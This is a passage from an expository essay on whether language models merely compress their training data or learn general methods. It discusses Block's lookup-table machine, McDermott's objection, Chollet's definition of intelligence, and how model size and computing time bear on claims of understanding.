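*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, replies that this is the wrong kind of compression. The post treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, much as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate, and generating text adds new randomness. In terms of the two-part code, the weights are the model of the data, and the accidents of wording are in the other part, which training leaves out.

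The concentrate analogy fits wording well, because there are many good ways to phrase a thought and the choice among them hardly matters. The blurry copy is a better description for a fact such as a museum's founding year, because adding random digits won't restore a lost date. This agrees with experiments in which compressed models lost rare facts but stayed fluent.

Nanda and colleagues' addition network gives the right answer even for pairs that weren't in its training data, so it isn't just a blurry copy of that data. A blurred list of sums would give answers that are close but wrong. The smallest description of the sums is the rule for computing them, so strong compression can produce a method rather than a worse copy.

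### Tables with gaps

A defender of the blurry-copy picture can answer that a model could do without a complete table by storing some examples and interpolating the rest, which means working out an answer from similar examples. Willison (2023) describes Chiang's analogy this way. Block had already suggested a hybrid that combined a relatively small number of conversation trees with a set of tricks like ELIZA's. He accepted that tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but thought they might do so for long enough to imitate an ordinary person.

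McDermott gives the example of a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks the machine to recall the name. A complete table needs a separate branch for every name the judge could have given, but a program that stores the name in a variable needs only one. That program has a simple memory and a rule for using it, so it is no longer just a table. According to McDermott, a few such tricks would barely reduce a tree of 10^17,500 nodes, and anyone who found enough of them would be doing serious research in artificial intelligence.

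In the running example, every stored reply would have to serve about 10^21 different 20-word questions. Fitting a reply to a particular question would therefore depend almost entirely on the rule that selects and adapts the replies, and calling that rule interpolation leaves its complexity mostly unspecified. A crude rule is enough for some tasks. For example, a program can often label a photograph correctly by copying the label of the most similar photograph in its memory. But in modular addition, copying the answer for the nearest stored pair would usually give the wrong number.

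A tester can check whether a model relies on a crude rule by making a small change to a question that should completely change the answer. For example, the tester might reverse one condition in a logic puzzle and leave the rest of the wording alone. A model that relies on surface similarity will tend to give the old answer. Success on many such pairs would show that the model is sensitive to the right differences, though it might achieve this with a large set of narrow heuristics rather than a single general method.

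### Having a skill and acquiring one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks are from that experience. He argues that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure because a developer can get almost any level of skill at a particular task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

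On this definition, Block's machine has no intelligence, even though it could appear to learn. Its tree contains conversations in which the judge teaches Aunt Bertha a card game and she gradually improves. But the team of writers wrote every move in advance, so the machine learns nothing from the lesson.

A weight file doesn't record how efficiently the model learned. Two 16 GB models could have the same scores even if one trained on ten times as much text. People seem to need far fewer words. Someone who heard or read 180 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about 4.4 billion words in 70 years. The running example's 160 billion tokens are roughly 107 billion words, or 24 such lifetimes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people also learn from sight and touch and start with what evolution has built into their brains, which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition.

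The finished file can also contain a method for learning. Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. To measure this ability, a tester needs unfamiliar tasks and a fixed number of examples. The size of the file and scores on familiar tasks can't replace such a test.

### What size can indicate

Size is most informative when the programs being compared behave the same way. If two programs answer the same wide range of new questions equally well, the smaller one has less room for stored answers and probably makes more use of structure that the questions share. The comparison should use compressed sizes and count any database or search tool that supplies part of the answers.

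When two models behave differently, the larger file may only hold more facts. A model ten times the size of the running example should do much better on Li's questions about rare facts, but it needn't be any better at algebra. A model may also be smaller just because it does less, as ELIZA is.

Size also leaves out computing time. The table compares four programs, including the exhaustive Go search described in the first section.

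| Program | Storage | Computation per reply or move | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing machine | More than the universe could hold | Very little | Converse sensibly for an hour |
| Exhaustive Go search | A few lines of code | Longer than the sun will last | Play perfect Go |
| ELIZA | About 200 lines | Very little | Respond to any remark, usually without much sense |
| Running example | 16 GB | About 16 billion operations per token | Answer questions on many subjects |

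The memorizing machine relies on a large amount of storage and the Go search on a large amount of computation, so neither needs any insight into its task. A program that performs well with modest amounts of both has to exploit some structure in the problem, which is why Aaronson's idea of efficiency covers time as well as memory and program length.

A larger file can sometimes be better evidence of understanding than a smaller one. AlphaZero's network is larger than a program that searches exhaustively, but it is better evidence of understanding because it needs far less computing time to choose a good move. A fair comparison of two language models should therefore give both the same computing time per answer.
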